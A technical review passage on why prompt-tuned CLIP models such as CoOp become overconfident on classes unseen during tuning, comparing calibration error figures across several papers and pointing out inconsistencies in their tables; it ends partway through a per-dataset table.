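# Overconfidence of prompt-tuned CLIP on classes not seen in tuning

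## How CLIP reports confidence, and how tuned prompts are tested on unseen classes

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) introduced CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), a model that classifies images by comparing them with written descriptions. To sort pet photographs by breed, a user writes one short description per breed, such as "a photo of a beagle, a type of pet", and CLIP assigns each photograph to the description that matches it best. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because the model needs no training on pets to do it.

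The wording of the descriptions strongly affects CLIP's accuracy. In *Learning to Prompt for Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2021) found that adding "a" before the class name raised accuracy by more than 5% on a dataset of everyday objects. Instead of searching for good wording by hand, they replaced the words around the class name with vectors and fitted those vectors to a few labelled images per class. This is called prompt tuning, and it leaves CLIP's own weights unchanged. The classes whose images are used for tuning are called base classes, and those that appear only at test time are called novel classes, or "new" classes in some papers.

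CLIP gives each predicted class a probability, which is its confidence in the prediction. This confidence is calibrated if it matches accuracy, so that about 80% of the predictions made with 80% confidence are correct. A doctor who acts on these probabilities needs them to be calibrated. After tuning with CoOp, the method of Zhou and colleagues, CLIP's confidence is far higher than its accuracy on classes not seen in tuning (novel classes), but stays roughly right on the classes used for tuning (base classes). Some related methods instead make its confidence on base classes too low.

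### From an image to a probability

CLIP has two encoders, neural networks that turn images and text respectively into vectors, or lists of numbers. In ViT-B/16, the version used in most calibration work, both vectors have 512 entries. Radford and colleagues trained the encoders together on 400 million image-caption pairs, in batches of 32,768. Training pulled each image's vector towards its own caption's vector and away from those of the other captions in the batch.

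To classify an image into one of $K$ classes, CLIP first computes a text embedding for each class. The text encoder splits a prompt such as "a photo of a dog" into tokens (words or pieces of words), replaces each token with a 512-entry word embedding, and passes the sequence through a transformer. The transformer's output at the end-of-text marker, after a linear projection, is the text embedding $\mathbf{w}_i$ of class $i$. These $K$ embeddings play the same role as the final-layer weights in an ordinary image classifier, so adding a class requires only its name and no new images.

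The image encoder turns the photograph into a vector $\mathbf{f}$. CLIP then takes the cosine similarity between $\mathbf{f}$ and each $\mathbf{w}_i$, which is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. It multiplies each cosine by a constant of 100, the logit scale, and feeds the results, known as logits, to the softmax function:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(100\cos(\mathbf{f}, \mathbf{w}_i))}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(100\cos(\mathbf{f}, \mathbf{w}_j))}$$

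The probabilities add up to 1. The predicted class is the one with the largest, and that largest value is the confidence.

Suppose there are three classes with cosines of 0.28, 0.26 and 0.25. The upper half of the table shows the formula applied to these cosines. In the lower half, the gaps between the cosines are 1.5 times as wide.

| | Class A | Class B | Class C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
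| Logit | 28 | 26 | 25 |
| Probability | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Cosine, gaps stretched by half | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.235 |
| Logit | 28 | 25 | 23.5 |
| Probability | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The prediction is class A both times, so accuracy is the same, but a shift of about 0.01 in two of the cosines raises confidence from 0.84 to 0.94. Confidence depends only on the gaps between the cosines, because adding the same amount to all three multiplies the numerator and the denominator by the same factor, which cancels.

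Raising the logit scale from 100 to 150 would have had the same effect as stretching the gaps. Temperature scaling, a common fix for badly calibrated models, works on the same principle. *Bridging the Confidence Gap* (2026) describes it as dividing all logits by one number, which changes the confidence but not the predicted class. Without any logit scale, the three cosines in the example would give probabilities of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33. CLIP needs a large scale because its training task was to find the right caption among 32,768. With a scale of 1, the right caption would get a probability of only about 0.0002, even if its cosine were 1 and all the others were −1.

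The notation varies between papers. In *Enabling Calibration In The Zero-Shot Inference of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023), LeVine and colleagues multiply the cosine by 100. Others divide it by a "temperature" of 0.01, which is equivalent. The hyperparameter table of the CLIP paper lists a "maximum temperature" of 100, meaning the multiplier. CLIP learned this value in pre-training. The divisor began at 0.07, a multiplier of about 14, and training kept it from going below 0.01, as *Understanding Transferable Representation Learning and Zero-shot Transfer in CLIP* (2023) notes. Prompt tuning keeps the multiplier fixed at 100, so it can change the confidence only by changing the cosines.

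Confidence also depends on the number of candidate class names. If the top class has a cosine similarity 0.03 higher than a single rival's, its probability is 0.95. With fifty rivals, each 0.03 lower, its probability is 0.29. A confidence value therefore applies only to the list of classes used to compute it, which becomes important when a test splits a dataset's classes into two groups.

### Text vectors for class names that had no part in the tuning

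**CoOp** (Context Optimization) replaces "a photo of a" with $M$ learned vectors, each the same length as a word embedding, followed by the word embeddings of the class name. All classes share the same $M$ vectors. Tuning adjusts them to minimise cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the softmax gives to the correct base class. The gradient, which determines the direction in which each number is adjusted, passes back through the frozen text encoder to the vectors. With $M = 4$, tuning changes 2,048 numbers in total.

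If a scene dataset has "cathedral" among its base classes and "wind farm" among its novel ones, then at test time the words "wind farm" go after the same learned vectors, and the text encoder produces a text embedding from the combination. That combination was never tested during tuning. The learned vectors are also hard to interpret. Zhou and colleagues looked up the vocabulary entries nearest to the vectors learned for pets and found "fluffy" and "paw" among them, but the full list made no sense as a phrase. They also built a version of CoOp with separate vectors for each class, but it has no obvious extension to classes outside the tuning set, so work on novel classes does not use it.

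**CoCoOp** (Conditional Context Optimization) makes the prompt depend on the image. In *Conditional Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2022) kept the shared vectors and added a small two-layer network, the Meta-Net, which maps the image vector to another vector $\boldsymbol{\pi}$. CoCoOp adds $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ to each shared vector before appending the class name, so "wind farm" has a different text embedding for every photograph. This makes CoCoOp slower, since the text encoder has to process every class name again for each image, and the team tuned with one image at a time.

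They reasoned that a fixed prompt suits the particular classes it was tuned on, while a prompt that describes each image should carry over to other classes, as a caption would. A later experiment casts doubt on this explanation, though not on the results. *A Closer Look at Conditional Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that feeding the Meta-Net fixed random noise instead of the image vector generalised better than CoCoOp on both base and novel classes. CoCoOp's gains over CoOp therefore seem not to come from information about the individual image.

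**MaPLe** (Multi-modal Prompt Learning; Khattak, Rasheed and colleagues, 2022) tunes prompts in both encoders. It inserts two learned tokens into the text encoder at each of the first nine of its twelve layers. A linear layer converts each text token into an image token for the corresponding layer of the image encoder. This coupling gave an average accuracy of 75.14% on novel classes, compared with 74.07% when the two encoders had independent tokens. The text encoder processes the name "wind farm" alongside learned tokens in most of its layers, much as in a deeper CoOp. MaPLe also changes the image vector, so a change in its cosines can come from either encoder. The other three methods use exactly the same image vector as zero-shot CLIP.

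**KgCoOp** (Knowledge-guided Context Optimization) has the same shared vectors as CoOp and differs only in the training objective. Yao, Zhang and Xu (2023), in *Visual-Language Prompt Tuning with Knowledge-guided Context Optimization*, added a penalty on the distance between each tuned text embedding $\mathbf{w}_i$ and the embedding $\mathbf{w}_i^{\text{clip}}$ that the hand-written prompt gives for the same class:

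$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{ce} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i=1}^{N_c}\lVert \mathbf{w}_i - \mathbf{w}_i^{\text{clip}}\rVert_2^2$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{ce}$ is CoOp's cross-entropy, $N_c$ is the number of base classes, and $\lambda$, set to 8, weights the penalty. This kind of penalty is called anchoring. The sum covers only base classes, so no term directly keeps the embedding of "wind farm" near its old position. Keeping "cathedral" near its old position still affects "wind farm" indirectly, because the same context vectors precede both names.

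### The base-to-novel protocol

Zhou and colleagues devised the usual test of novel classes for the CoCoOp paper. It splits the classes in each of 11 public image datasets into two equal groups and tunes only on images from one group, the base classes, with 16 randomly chosen labelled images ("shots") per class. If the number of classes is odd, the base group has the extra one. The image encoder is ViT-B/16, the best one available to them in CLIP, and each reported number is the average of three runs. The table gives the size of each task, with class totals from the CoOp paper and image counts from the split that Wang and colleagues used to measure calibration.

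| Dataset | Subject | Base / novel classes | Tuning images | Novel-class test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | everyday objects | 500 / 500 | 8,000 | 25,000 |
| Caltech101 | everyday objects | 50 / 50 | 800 | 916 |
| OxfordPets | cat and dog breeds | 19 / 18 | 304 | 1,788 |
| StanfordCars | car models | 98 / 98 | 1,568 | 4,039 |
| Flowers102 | flower species | 51 / 51 | 816 | 1,410 |
| Food101 | dishes | 51 / 50 | 816 | 15,000 |
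| FGVCAircraft | aircraft models | 50 / 50 | 800 | 1,667 |
| SUN397 | scenes | 199 / 198 | 3,184 | 9,900 |
| DTD | textures | 24 / 23 | 384 | 828 |
| EuroSAT | satellite images | 5 / 5 | 80 | 3,900 |
| UCF101 | human actions | 51 / 50 | 816 | 1,849 |

After tuning, the evaluation compares test images from novel classes only with novel class names, and test images from base classes only with base names. Zero-shot CLIP's accuracy is consistent with the use of separate lists. It averages 69.34% on the base half and 74.22% on the novel half, but 65.22% in a further experiment where Zhou and colleagues put all of a dataset's names on one list, as expected when the list is longer. The separate lists also affect confidence. A novel image on EuroSAT has five possible names, so the confidence cannot fall below 0.20, while on ImageNet it could in principle go as low as 0.002. A deployed system would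 often face base and novel classes at once, and the protocol does not measure calibration in that situation.

The same accuracy figures show that the two halves are not equally hard, so the split may explain part of the difference when a tuned prompt does worse on novel classes than on base classes. Comparing the tuned prompt with zero-shot CLIP on the same half is cleaner, because both are tested on the same classes.

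Later papers keep the protocol but sometimes change its settings. The CoCoOp paper uses four context vectors for CoOp, initialized from the embeddings of "a photo of a". *Open-Vocabulary Calibration for Fine-tuned CLIP* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), the first paper to measure calibration under this protocol, uses 16 for both CoOp and KgCoOp. Its calibration error for CoOp and the CoCoOp paper's accuracy for CoOp therefore come from slightly different prompts.

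### Measuring calibration, and the missing sign

A classifier is perfectly calibrated if, for every $q$, a share $q$ of the predictions it makes with confidence $q$ is correct. Researchers can't check this at every value of $q$, so they sort the test predictions into bins by confidence (0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on) and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy.

A reliability diagram plots each bin's accuracy on the vertical axis against its confidence on the horizontal axis. If the model is perfectly calibrated, the bins lie on the diagonal. The model is overconfident in bins below the diagonal, where accuracy is lower than confidence, and underconfident in bins above it.

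Expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the diagram into one number. With $N$ predictions in $G$ bins $b_1, \dots, b_G$,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{g=1}^{G}\frac{|b_g|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(b_g) - \text{conf}(b_g)\bigr|$$

where $|b_g|$ is the number of predictions in a bin and acc and conf are its accuracy and average confidence. Papers usually give the result in percentage points, so an ECE of 4 means that confidence and accuracy differ by four points in a typical bin.

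The absolute value in the formula discards the direction of the error. Three hypothetical classifiers each make 100 predictions, 50 with a confidence of 0.60 and 50 with 0.90.

| Classifier | Correct at confidence 0.60 | Correct at confidence 0.90 | ECE | Average confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 25 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 0.10 | +0.10 |
| Q | 35 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 0.10 | −0.10 |
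| R | 35 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 0.10 | 0 |

P and Q have the same ECE, although P is overconfident throughout and Q is underconfident throughout. The signed gap in the last column distinguishes them. But R is underconfident at 0.60 and overconfident at 0.90, and these errors cancel in the signed gap. Seeing both errors requires the reliability diagram or a signed gap for each bin.

Cases like R occur in practice. Wang and colleagues report signed gaps for each bin on the texture dataset DTD, where a prompt tuned with MaPLe is underconfident by 12.8 points in the bin labelled 0.3 and overconfident by 38.1 points in the bin labelled 0.7. They also use a signed version of the error, ECE\*, in their class-by-class plots, with positive values for overconfidence. Most published tables contain plain ECE, so a high value on novel classes is evidence of overconfidence only together with one of these signed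 measures.

Even a perfectly calibrated classifier would also have a nonzero ECE on a finite test set, because the accuracy in each bin fluctuates by chance and ECE counts fluctuations in either direction as error. If such a classifier spread its predictions evenly over ten bins, its ECE would be roughly 3.4 points on DTD's 828 novel test images and about 0.6 on ImageNet's 25,000. Real confidences are not spread evenly, so these are only rough floors, but differences of a point or two on the small datasets deserve little weight.

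Some calibration papers also report maximum calibration error, which is usually defined as the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any single bin. In *Understanding and Mitigating Miscalibration in Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models*, Wang, Li and Wei (2025) report a maximum calibration error of 0.97 and an ECE of 3.58 for zero-shot CLIP on base classes. This is impossible under the usual definition, because the largest gap cannot be smaller than the weighted average of the gaps. Presumably their code weights each gap by the size of its bin before picking the largest. ECE is therefore the better measure for comparing papers.

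### Calibration before any tuning

Zero-shot CLIP, the baseline for this report, is fairly well calibrated. Both calibration papers cite Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, for the claim that its confidence is good without any adjustment. Under the base-to-novel protocol, Wang and colleagues measured an average ECE over the 11 datasets of 3.58 on the base halves and 4.43 on the novel halves. Wang, Li and Wei, two of whom also worked on the first measurement, found the same 3.58 on base classes and 4.61 on novel ones. CoOp's ECE on novel classes is about three times that of zero-shot CLIP.

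On novel classes, the error ranges from 1.60 on Caltech101 to 9.12 on EuroSAT, with DTD at 6.86 and FGVCAircraft at 6.55. EuroSAT also has the highest error on base classes, 8.35, so CLIP has trouble with satellite images even before tuning. By the estimate above, chance could account for perhaps half of DTD's error but very little of EuroSAT's, since EuroSAT's novel half has 3,900 test images. CLIP is therefore well calibrated on average, but less so on a few of the datasets.

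Reliability diagrams show whether the remaining error is overconfidence or underconfidence. In the diagrams Wang, Li and Wei drew for StanfordCars, zero-shot CLIP stays close to the diagonal on both base and novel classes. CoOp is close to the diagonal on base classes but overconfident on novel ones, while KgCoOp is underconfident on base classes and close to the diagonal on novel ones.

Hand-written prompts give the baseline, zero-shot CLIP, a slight advantage. Zhou and colleagues point out in the CoCoOp paper that people tuned the prompt for each dataset intensively, using all the classes in the test data. One such prompt is "a centered satellite photo of". These prompts therefore suit the novel classes as well as the base ones, whereas CoOp learns its prompt from only half of the class names.

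## Benchmark measurements on base and novel classes

Over the 11 datasets of the base-to-novel protocol, Wang and colleagues measured an average novel-class ECE of 13.84 for CoOp, against 4.43 for zero-shot CLIP. Three later papers report values between 12.45 and 14.58 for CoOp. Most other prompt-tuning methods increase novel-class ECE much less. Several do not increase it on average, although some of these are worse calibrated than zero-shot CLIP on the base classes.

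### Average error by method

Wang and colleagues tuned CLIP with seven methods and found that the tuned models tended to be underconfident on base classes and overconfident on novel classes, which were not used in tuning.

Besides CoOp, CoCoOp, MaPLe and KgCoOp, they tested ProDA (Prompt Distribution Learning), which learns a distribution of prompts instead of a single one, and ProGrad (Prompt-aligned Gradient), which favours updates consistent with zero-shot CLIP. The last method, PromptSRC (Prompting with Self-regulating Constraints), tunes prompts in both encoders and uses zero-shot CLIP as a teacher to keep the tuned model close to it.

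Wang, Li and Wei measured five of these seven again and added four newer methods: DEPT (Decoupled Prompt Tuning), TCP (Textual-based Class-aware Prompt tuning), CoPrompt (Consistency-guided Prompt learning) and PromptKD, which trains prompts to copy the outputs of another model. *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (Sharifdeen, Shamshad and colleagues, 2026) reports on the original seven. *M-PFT* (Ahamed, Ansaff and colleagues, 2026) covers the same seven and two recent methods, HiCroPL, which passes information between text and image prompts in both directions, and MMRL, which learns in a representation space that images and text share.

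All four teams also propose a correction for the error, and a high baseline error makes a correction look better, so the baselines are worth checking closely. Each table cell gives the average ECE on base classes, then on novel classes. An asterisk marks an average over ten datasets, excluding ImageNet.

| Method | Wang and colleagues, 2024 | Wang, Li and Wei, 2025 | Sharifdeen and colleagues, 2026 | Ahamed and colleagues, 2026 |
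|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 3.58 / 4.43 | 3.58 / 4.61 | 3.58 / 4.43 | 3.79\* / 4.65\* |
| CoOp | 2.95 / 13.84 | 3.07 / 14.58 | 6.35 / 12.45 | 6.82\* / 12.63\* |
| DEPT | – | 6.04 / 14.58 | – | – |
| CoCoOp | 3.71 / 6.29 | 3.60 / 6.14 | 4.52\* / 5.55\* | 4.52\* / 5.55\* |
| MaPLe | 2.76 / 5.77 | 2.75 / 5.46 | 3.19\* / 5.76 | 3.29\* / 6.18\* |
| CoPrompt | – | 2.56 / 5.96 | – | – |
| ProDA | 5.11 / 4.27 | – | 4.02\* / 9.03\* | 4.02\* / 9.03\* |
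| KgCoOp | 5.83 / 4.36 | 5.82 / 4.48 | 6.02 / 3.71 | 6.37\* / 3.90\* |
| ProGrad | 5.76 / 4.22 | – | 5.15\* / 4.52\* | 5.15\* / 4.52\* |
| PromptSRC | 3.76 / 3.84 | 3.75 / 4.15 | 4.26\* / 4.57\* | 4.26\* / 4.57\* |
| TCP | – | 4.71 / 4.07 | – | – |
| PromptKD | – | 4.73 / 4.38 | – | – |
| HiCroPL | – | – | – | 3.81\* / 3.69\* |
| MMRL | – | – | – | 2.66\* / 3.72\* |

In every column, CoOp's novel-class calibration error is 2.7 to 3.2 times that of zero-shot CLIP. DEPT and CoOp have the same value, 14.58, but DEPT's base-class error is twice CoOp's and its other calibration metrics differ, so the match is probably a coincidence. CoCoOp and MaPLe are about one to two points above zero-shot CLIP.

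The choice of bins hardly affects the measured calibration error. Wang and colleagues also computed adaptive calibration error (ACE), a variant of ECE with the same number of predictions in each bin, and got 13.76 for CoOp.

Differences between runs are too small to explain the gap of eight to ten points between CoOp and zero-shot CLIP. Sharifdeen and colleagues tuned CoCoOp and KgCoOp with three random seeds and report the variance of the novel-class ECE on nine datasets, which averages 2.53 for CoCoOp and 0.58 for KgCoOp. If the datasets vary independently, the nine-dataset average has a standard deviation of about half a point for CoCoOp and a quarter of a point for KgCoOp, and averaging three runs makes it smaller still. The 0.07-point gap between KgCoOp and zero-shot CLIP in the 2024 column is small enough to be chance.

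The methods were trained differently, so the rows differ in more than prompt design. Wang and colleagues trained CoOp for 200 epochs, CoCoOp for 10 and MaPLe for 5. They list a prompt depth of 0 for MaPLe, but Khattak and colleagues inserted prompts at nine layers, so either this MaPLe is a shallower version or the listed depth is a misprint.

CoOp and KgCoOp give a cleaner comparison because both ran for 200 epochs with a batch size of 32 and a learning rate of 0.002, so they differ only in KgCoOp's anchoring penalty. With the penalty, the novel-class error falls from 13.84 to 4.36 and the base-class error rises from 2.95 to 5.83.

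### Methods that keep the novel-class error low

Prompt tuning therefore does not always harm calibration on novel classes. KgCoOp, ProGrad and PromptSRC are no worse calibrated there than zero-shot CLIP. Wang, Li and Wei found the same for KgCoOp and PromptSRC, and also for TCP and PromptKD. They call these methods "regularization-based" because each adds a term that limits how far tuning can move the model. But CoPrompt, which belongs to the same group, has a novel-class calibration error of 5.96, more than a point above zero-shot CLIP.

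In the supplement of Sharifdeen and colleagues, ProGrad and PromptSRC have average errors of 4.52 and 4.57, marginally better than zero-shot CLIP's 4.66 over the same ten datasets. The supplement lists a lower average for zero-shot CLIP, 4.43, because it includes an eleventh dataset.

Methods with low calibration error on novel classes usually have higher error on base classes than zero-shot CLIP. KgCoOp and ProGrad have base-class errors of 5.83 and 5.76, compared with 3.58 for zero-shot CLIP. Reliability diagrams show that KgCoOp is underconfident on base classes, because tuning raises its accuracy while its confidence stays near the old level. PromptSRC has a base-class error of 3.76, which is only 0.18 above zero-shot CLIP, a difference that could easily be noise.

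Reported results for ProDA conflict. Its novel-class error is 4.27 in the 2024 study (4.54 without ImageNet) but 9.03 in the tables of Sharifdeen and colleagues. Their bibliography entry for ProDA leads to the KgCoOp paper, so it is unclear which implementation they ran. Until someone resolves this, the ProDA results are not evidence for or against the effect.

MMRL has the best overall result and is the only method in the table with a lower ECE than zero-shot CLIP on both base classes (by 1.13 points) and novel classes (by 0.93). HiCroPL is level with zero-shot CLIP on base classes and about a point better on novel ones. Ahamed and colleagues report that the standard deviation of MMRL's ECE across seeds averages 0.29 on base classes and 0.47 on novel classes, so its advantage is probably real. But only one of the four papers tested MMRL and HiCroPL.

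Wang and colleagues tested FLYP (Finetune Like You Pretrain), which updates all the weights of both encoders. Its average novel-class error was 13.27, nearly as high as CoOp's, so freezing CLIP's weights does not cause the overconfidence.

Wang, Li and Wei tested two methods that adapt the image side instead. Visual prompt tuning adds learned tokens to the image encoder, and CLIP-Adapter adds a small trainable network after it. On four datasets (Flowers102, StanfordCars, DTD and UCF101), novel-class error averaged 6.99 for visual prompt tuning and 6.71 for CLIP-Adapter. In the 2024 results, the averages for the same datasets are 19.2 for CoOp and 5.15 for zero-shot CLIP. Image-side tuning therefore seems to add much less error than CoOp does, though this comparison uses figures from two papers.

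### The disagreement over CoOp on base classes

Wang and colleagues report that CoOp improves calibration on base classes, lowering ECE from 3.58 without tuning to 2.95. Wang, Li and Wei report an ECE of 3.07 for CoOp, and Sharifdeen and colleagues report 6.35, which would mean that CoOp worsens calibration on base classes as well as novel ones.

The FGVCAircraft dataset accounts for about half of the difference. Its base-class ECE is 5.56 in the 2024 table and 25.70 in the table of Sharifdeen and colleagues, which adds 1.8 points to the difference between the 11-dataset averages. Without FGVCAircraft, the averages still differ, at 2.69 and 4.41.

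The ACE for the same cell is also 25.70, so the figure is not a simple typing error. But it seems specific to one set of runs. When Sharifdeen and colleagues tuned CoOp with two other image encoders, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32, the base-class ECE on FGVCAircraft was only 2.62 and 3.12. Different training settings could be responsible. Sharifdeen and colleagues state a learning rate of 0.005 and a batch size of 8 for all experiments, while Wang and colleagues used 0.002 and 32 for CoOp. But Sharifdeen and colleagues also write that they followed the recommended settings of each baseline, so CoOp's actual settings are unclear.

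Papers also disagree about the direction of the base-class error. Sharifdeen et al. and Ahamed et al. describe prompt-tuned CLIP as underconfident on base classes. Wang, Li and Wei describe CoOp as well calibrated on them and only methods like KgCoOp as underconfident. The main tables of all four papers report only unsigned averages for base classes, so the evidence for the direction comes from the papers' text and from reliability diagrams for individual datasets.

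Accuracy and ECE together do limit what the average confidence can be. The signed gaps of the bins can cancel when one averages them, while the absolute gaps in ECE cannot, so

$$\bigl|\,\text{average confidence} - \text{accuracy}\,\bigr| \le \text{ECE}$$

ECE equals the gap between average confidence and accuracy when every bin errs in the same direction. On the base half of FGVCAircraft, CoOp's accuracy in the disputed run is 35.23% and its ECE is 25.70, so its average confidence lies between 9.5% (pure underconfidence) and 60.9% (pure overconfidence). By the same reasoning, zero-shot CLIP's average confidence on these images is at least 24.7%, so tuning would have to cut it by more than half to reach 9.5%. That is implausible because the cross-entropy loss rewards a high probability for the correct class. An average of 60.9% is far more plausible for a prompt that has overfitted its training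 images. On the novel half, CoOp's ECE (30.44) is larger than its accuracy (24.79%), so underconfidence alone is impossible because it would require a negative average confidence.

An experiment by Wang and colleagues gives indirect evidence about CoOp's confidence on the base classes of other datasets. They fitted a temperature for each dataset on held-out images of base classes and applied it to the novel classes. This lowered the novel-class calibration error on FGVCAircraft, SUN397, DTD and ImageNet. Since CoOp is overconfident on novel classes, the temperature must have softened the probabilities on these four datasets, which it would do only if CoOp was overconfident on the base images too. The error rose on the other seven datasets, most clearly on StanfordCars, Flowers102, EuroSAT and UCF101, which suggests that the temperature had sharpened the probabilities to correct underconfidence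 on base classes.

CoOp therefore seems to be overconfident on the base classes of some datasets and underconfident on those of others. FGVCAircraft, DTD and SUN397 are also the three datasets on which Sharifdeen and colleagues measured CoOp's largest base-class errors. Much of the 6.35 they report is most likely overconfidence, contrary to their description.

The apparent benefit of their remedy, a pair of extra training penalties, also depends on the baseline. The penalties lower CoOp's base-class ECE from 6.35 to 2.93, but plain CoOp already had an ECE of 2.95 in the 2024 study.

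### How independent the four papers are

The four papers with similar results come from two groups and share some of their numbers, so they are not four independent replications. The 2024 and 2025 papers share two authors, and Kaiyang Zhou, CoOp's first author, worked on the 2024 paper. Muhammad Haris Khan worked on both 2026 papers.

Between the 2024 and 2025 papers, the averages of the five shared methods differ by at most 0.12 points on base classes and by up to 0.74 on novel classes. Zero-shot CLIP's error is the same in both papers on base classes but differs by 0.18 points on novel classes. Zero-shot CLIP isn't trained, so its results don't vary randomly between runs, and the team must have changed something in the novel-class test, such as a prompt or the selection of images. Differences of a few tenths of a point between the two papers may therefore have nothing to do with tuning.

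The October 2026 paper by Ahamed and colleagues contains hardly any new measurements of CLIP with the older methods. Averaging the results of Sharifdeen and colleagues over the ten datasets other than ImageNet gives errors on base and novel classes of 6.82 and 12.63 for CoOp, and 6.37 and 3.90 for KgCoOp. Ahamed and colleagues print the same values, and the accuracies also match to two decimals. For CoCoOp, ProDA, ProGrad and PromptSRC, all the averages are identical in the two papers. MaPLe's accuracies are identical too, but its errors differ slightly (3.29 instead of 3.19 on base classes). Reusing a baseline from the same laboratory is common practice, but it means that 12.63 is not a second confirmation of 12.45.

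The tables of Sharifdeen and colleagues seem to include some numbers from the 2024 study. Separate tuning runs would rarely agree to two decimals on even one value, but three of their 22 ECE values for CoOp match the study's exactly: 1.65 for ImageNet's base classes, 10.69 for its novel classes and 13.70 for the novel classes of SUN397. After temperature scaling, the value for ImageNet's novel classes is 7.33 in both papers.

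The ACE values in their supplement are another sign of reuse. ACE and ECE are normally close when computed from the same predictions. But on the novel classes of Flowers102, their paper lists an ACE of 18.33 and an ECE of 12.13 for CoOp, while the 2024 study lists an ECE of 18.34. Most of the other ACE values in that row are also within a few hundredths of a point of the 2024 ECE values. At least part of the row probably comes from the earlier runs.

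The main finding holds without the reused values. Without ImageNet and SUN397, the two datasets with matching cells, CoOp's novel-class ECE averages 12.5 in the tables of Sharifdeen and colleagues and 14.2 in the 2024 study. Zero-shot CLIP averages 4.8 on the same nine datasets. So a second group has found an effect of similar size on datasets where its ECE values differ from the older ones.

Ahamed and colleagues also tested SigLIP, a later model similar to CLIP that the other three papers do not cover. On ten datasets, CoOp's novel-class error with SigLIP was 6.94, compared with 3.22 for the untuned model. KgCoOp (3.48) and ProGrad (3.42) again stayed close to the untuned model. The increase is smaller than with CLIP, but the pattern across these methods is similar.

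### Other problems in the tables

Some comparisons between models with and without calibration methods use different tuning runs. Temperature scaling doesn't change the predicted class, so it can't change accuracy. But in Sharifdeen and colleagues' tables, CoOp's base-class accuracy rises with temperature scaling from 35.23% to 42.00% on FGVCAircraft, and from 81.00% to 83.06% on average over all datasets. The scaled rows must come from other tuning runs, so the drop in base-class ECE from 6.35 to 2.96 is not due to scaling alone.

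The same tables compare CoOp with DAC (Distance-Aware Calibration), the correction that Wang and colleagues proposed. The DAC values for CoOp and MaPLe all match those in the 2024 paper, so the corrected results come from the 2024 runs, while the uncorrected baseline comes mostly from other runs. In the KgCoOp section, ten of the eleven DAC values match the 2024 paper. The exception is ImageNet, listed as 4.32, which is the 2024 average over all datasets. The 2024 value for ImageNet is 1.83, so someone seems to have copied the average into the wrong column.

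Sharifdeen and colleagues test a remedy called ZS-Norm, which rescales the logits to resemble those of zero-shot CLIP. Their base-class table contains novel-class results in the row for KgCoOp with ZS-Norm. Accuracy and ECE in that row match the novel-class table on ten of the eleven datasets, all except ImageNet. The row's average ECE of 4.24 is therefore not a valid base-class result.

MaPLe's base-class average of 3.19 leaves out ImageNet, while the averages for CoOp and KgCoOp in the same table include it. With ImageNet, MaPLe's average is 3.11.

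Wang, Li and Wei combine the base-class and novel-class errors in a column that they label "HM", for harmonic mean. The values are in fact arithmetic means. CoOp's value is 8.82, half the sum of 3.07 and 14.58, while the harmonic mean would be

$$\frac{2 \times 3.07 \times 14.58}{3.07 + 14.58} = 5.07$$

The mislabelled column is more useful than a harmonic mean would be. A harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of two numbers, which suits accuracies because a method that fails on either base or novel classes gets a low score. With errors, a method that does well on one set of classes and badly on the other still gets a low mean error. By harmonic mean, CoOp (5.07) and KgCoOp (5.06) would be practically tied, although CoOp's novel-class error is three times as large. Their arithmetic means are 8.82 and 5.15.

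### Limits of averages and of separate class lists

Averaging an unsigned ECE over datasets makes it more ambiguous. A method that is overconfident by four points on one dataset and underconfident by four points on another has an average ECE of at least 4, as does a method that is overconfident by four points on both. Lowering the logit scale would help the second method on both datasets but the first on only one. The reliability diagrams and signed plots clearly indicate that CoOp is overconfident on novel classes. For methods whose average ECE is close to that of zero-shot CLIP, the table can't show whether the average combines small errors in opposite directions.

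The table also has no results for images classified against base and novel names together. Suppose an image shows a novel class, and the logit of the correct name is 28, while the 49 other novel names each have 22. The model's confidence in the correct name is 0.89. If 50 base names join the list, each also with a logit of 22, the prediction is still correct, but its confidence falls to 0.80. If one of the base names instead has a logit of 29, the model wrongly predicts that base class with a confidence of 0.69.

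With a joint list of base and novel class names, overconfidence on novel classes could grow or shrink, depending on how often novel images are assigned to base classes with high confidence. The errors measured separately on the two halves do not determine how often this happens. If tuning raises the logits of base names only for base images, novel images may lose little accuracy, and the longer list could even reduce overconfidence. If tuning raises them for all images, many novel images would be misclassified in this way.

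A joint list also complicates any correction that treats the two groups differently. The benchmark evaluator knows which half each image comes from, but in use the correction has to rely on the model's prediction. DAC, for example, lowers the logit scale only when the predicted class is novel, so it would not correct the model's confidence on a novel image mistaken for a base class.

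## How the gap varies with dataset, shots and image encoder

CoOp's ECE on novel classes averages 13.84 but varies widely by dataset. It is 1.83 on OxfordPets, lower than zero-shot CLIP's 3.42, but 26.86 on DTD, a texture dataset, and 28.44 on FGVCAircraft. DTD and FGVCAircraft account for 40% of the rise in average ECE over zero-shot CLIP, and adding UCF101 and Flowers102 brings the share to two thirds.

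### Novel-class error on each dataset

The table lists the novel-class ECE that Wang and colleagues measured with 16 shots and ViT-B/16. The last column is CoOp's average confidence minus its accuracy, calculated from two tables in their appendix. A positive value means overconfidence. The appendix gives confidence to only two decimals, so this column is accurate to about half a point.

| Dataset | Zero-shot CLIP | CoOp | CoCoOp | MaPLe | KgCoOp | CoOp, confidence minus accuracy |
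|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGVCAircraft | 6.55 | 28.44 | 11.26 | 10.38 | 12.53 | +28 |
| DTD | 6.86 | 26.86 | 15.71 | 15.71 | 7.03 | +27 |
| UCF101 | 5.52 | 19.24 | 4.48 | 2.38 | 2.64 | +20 |
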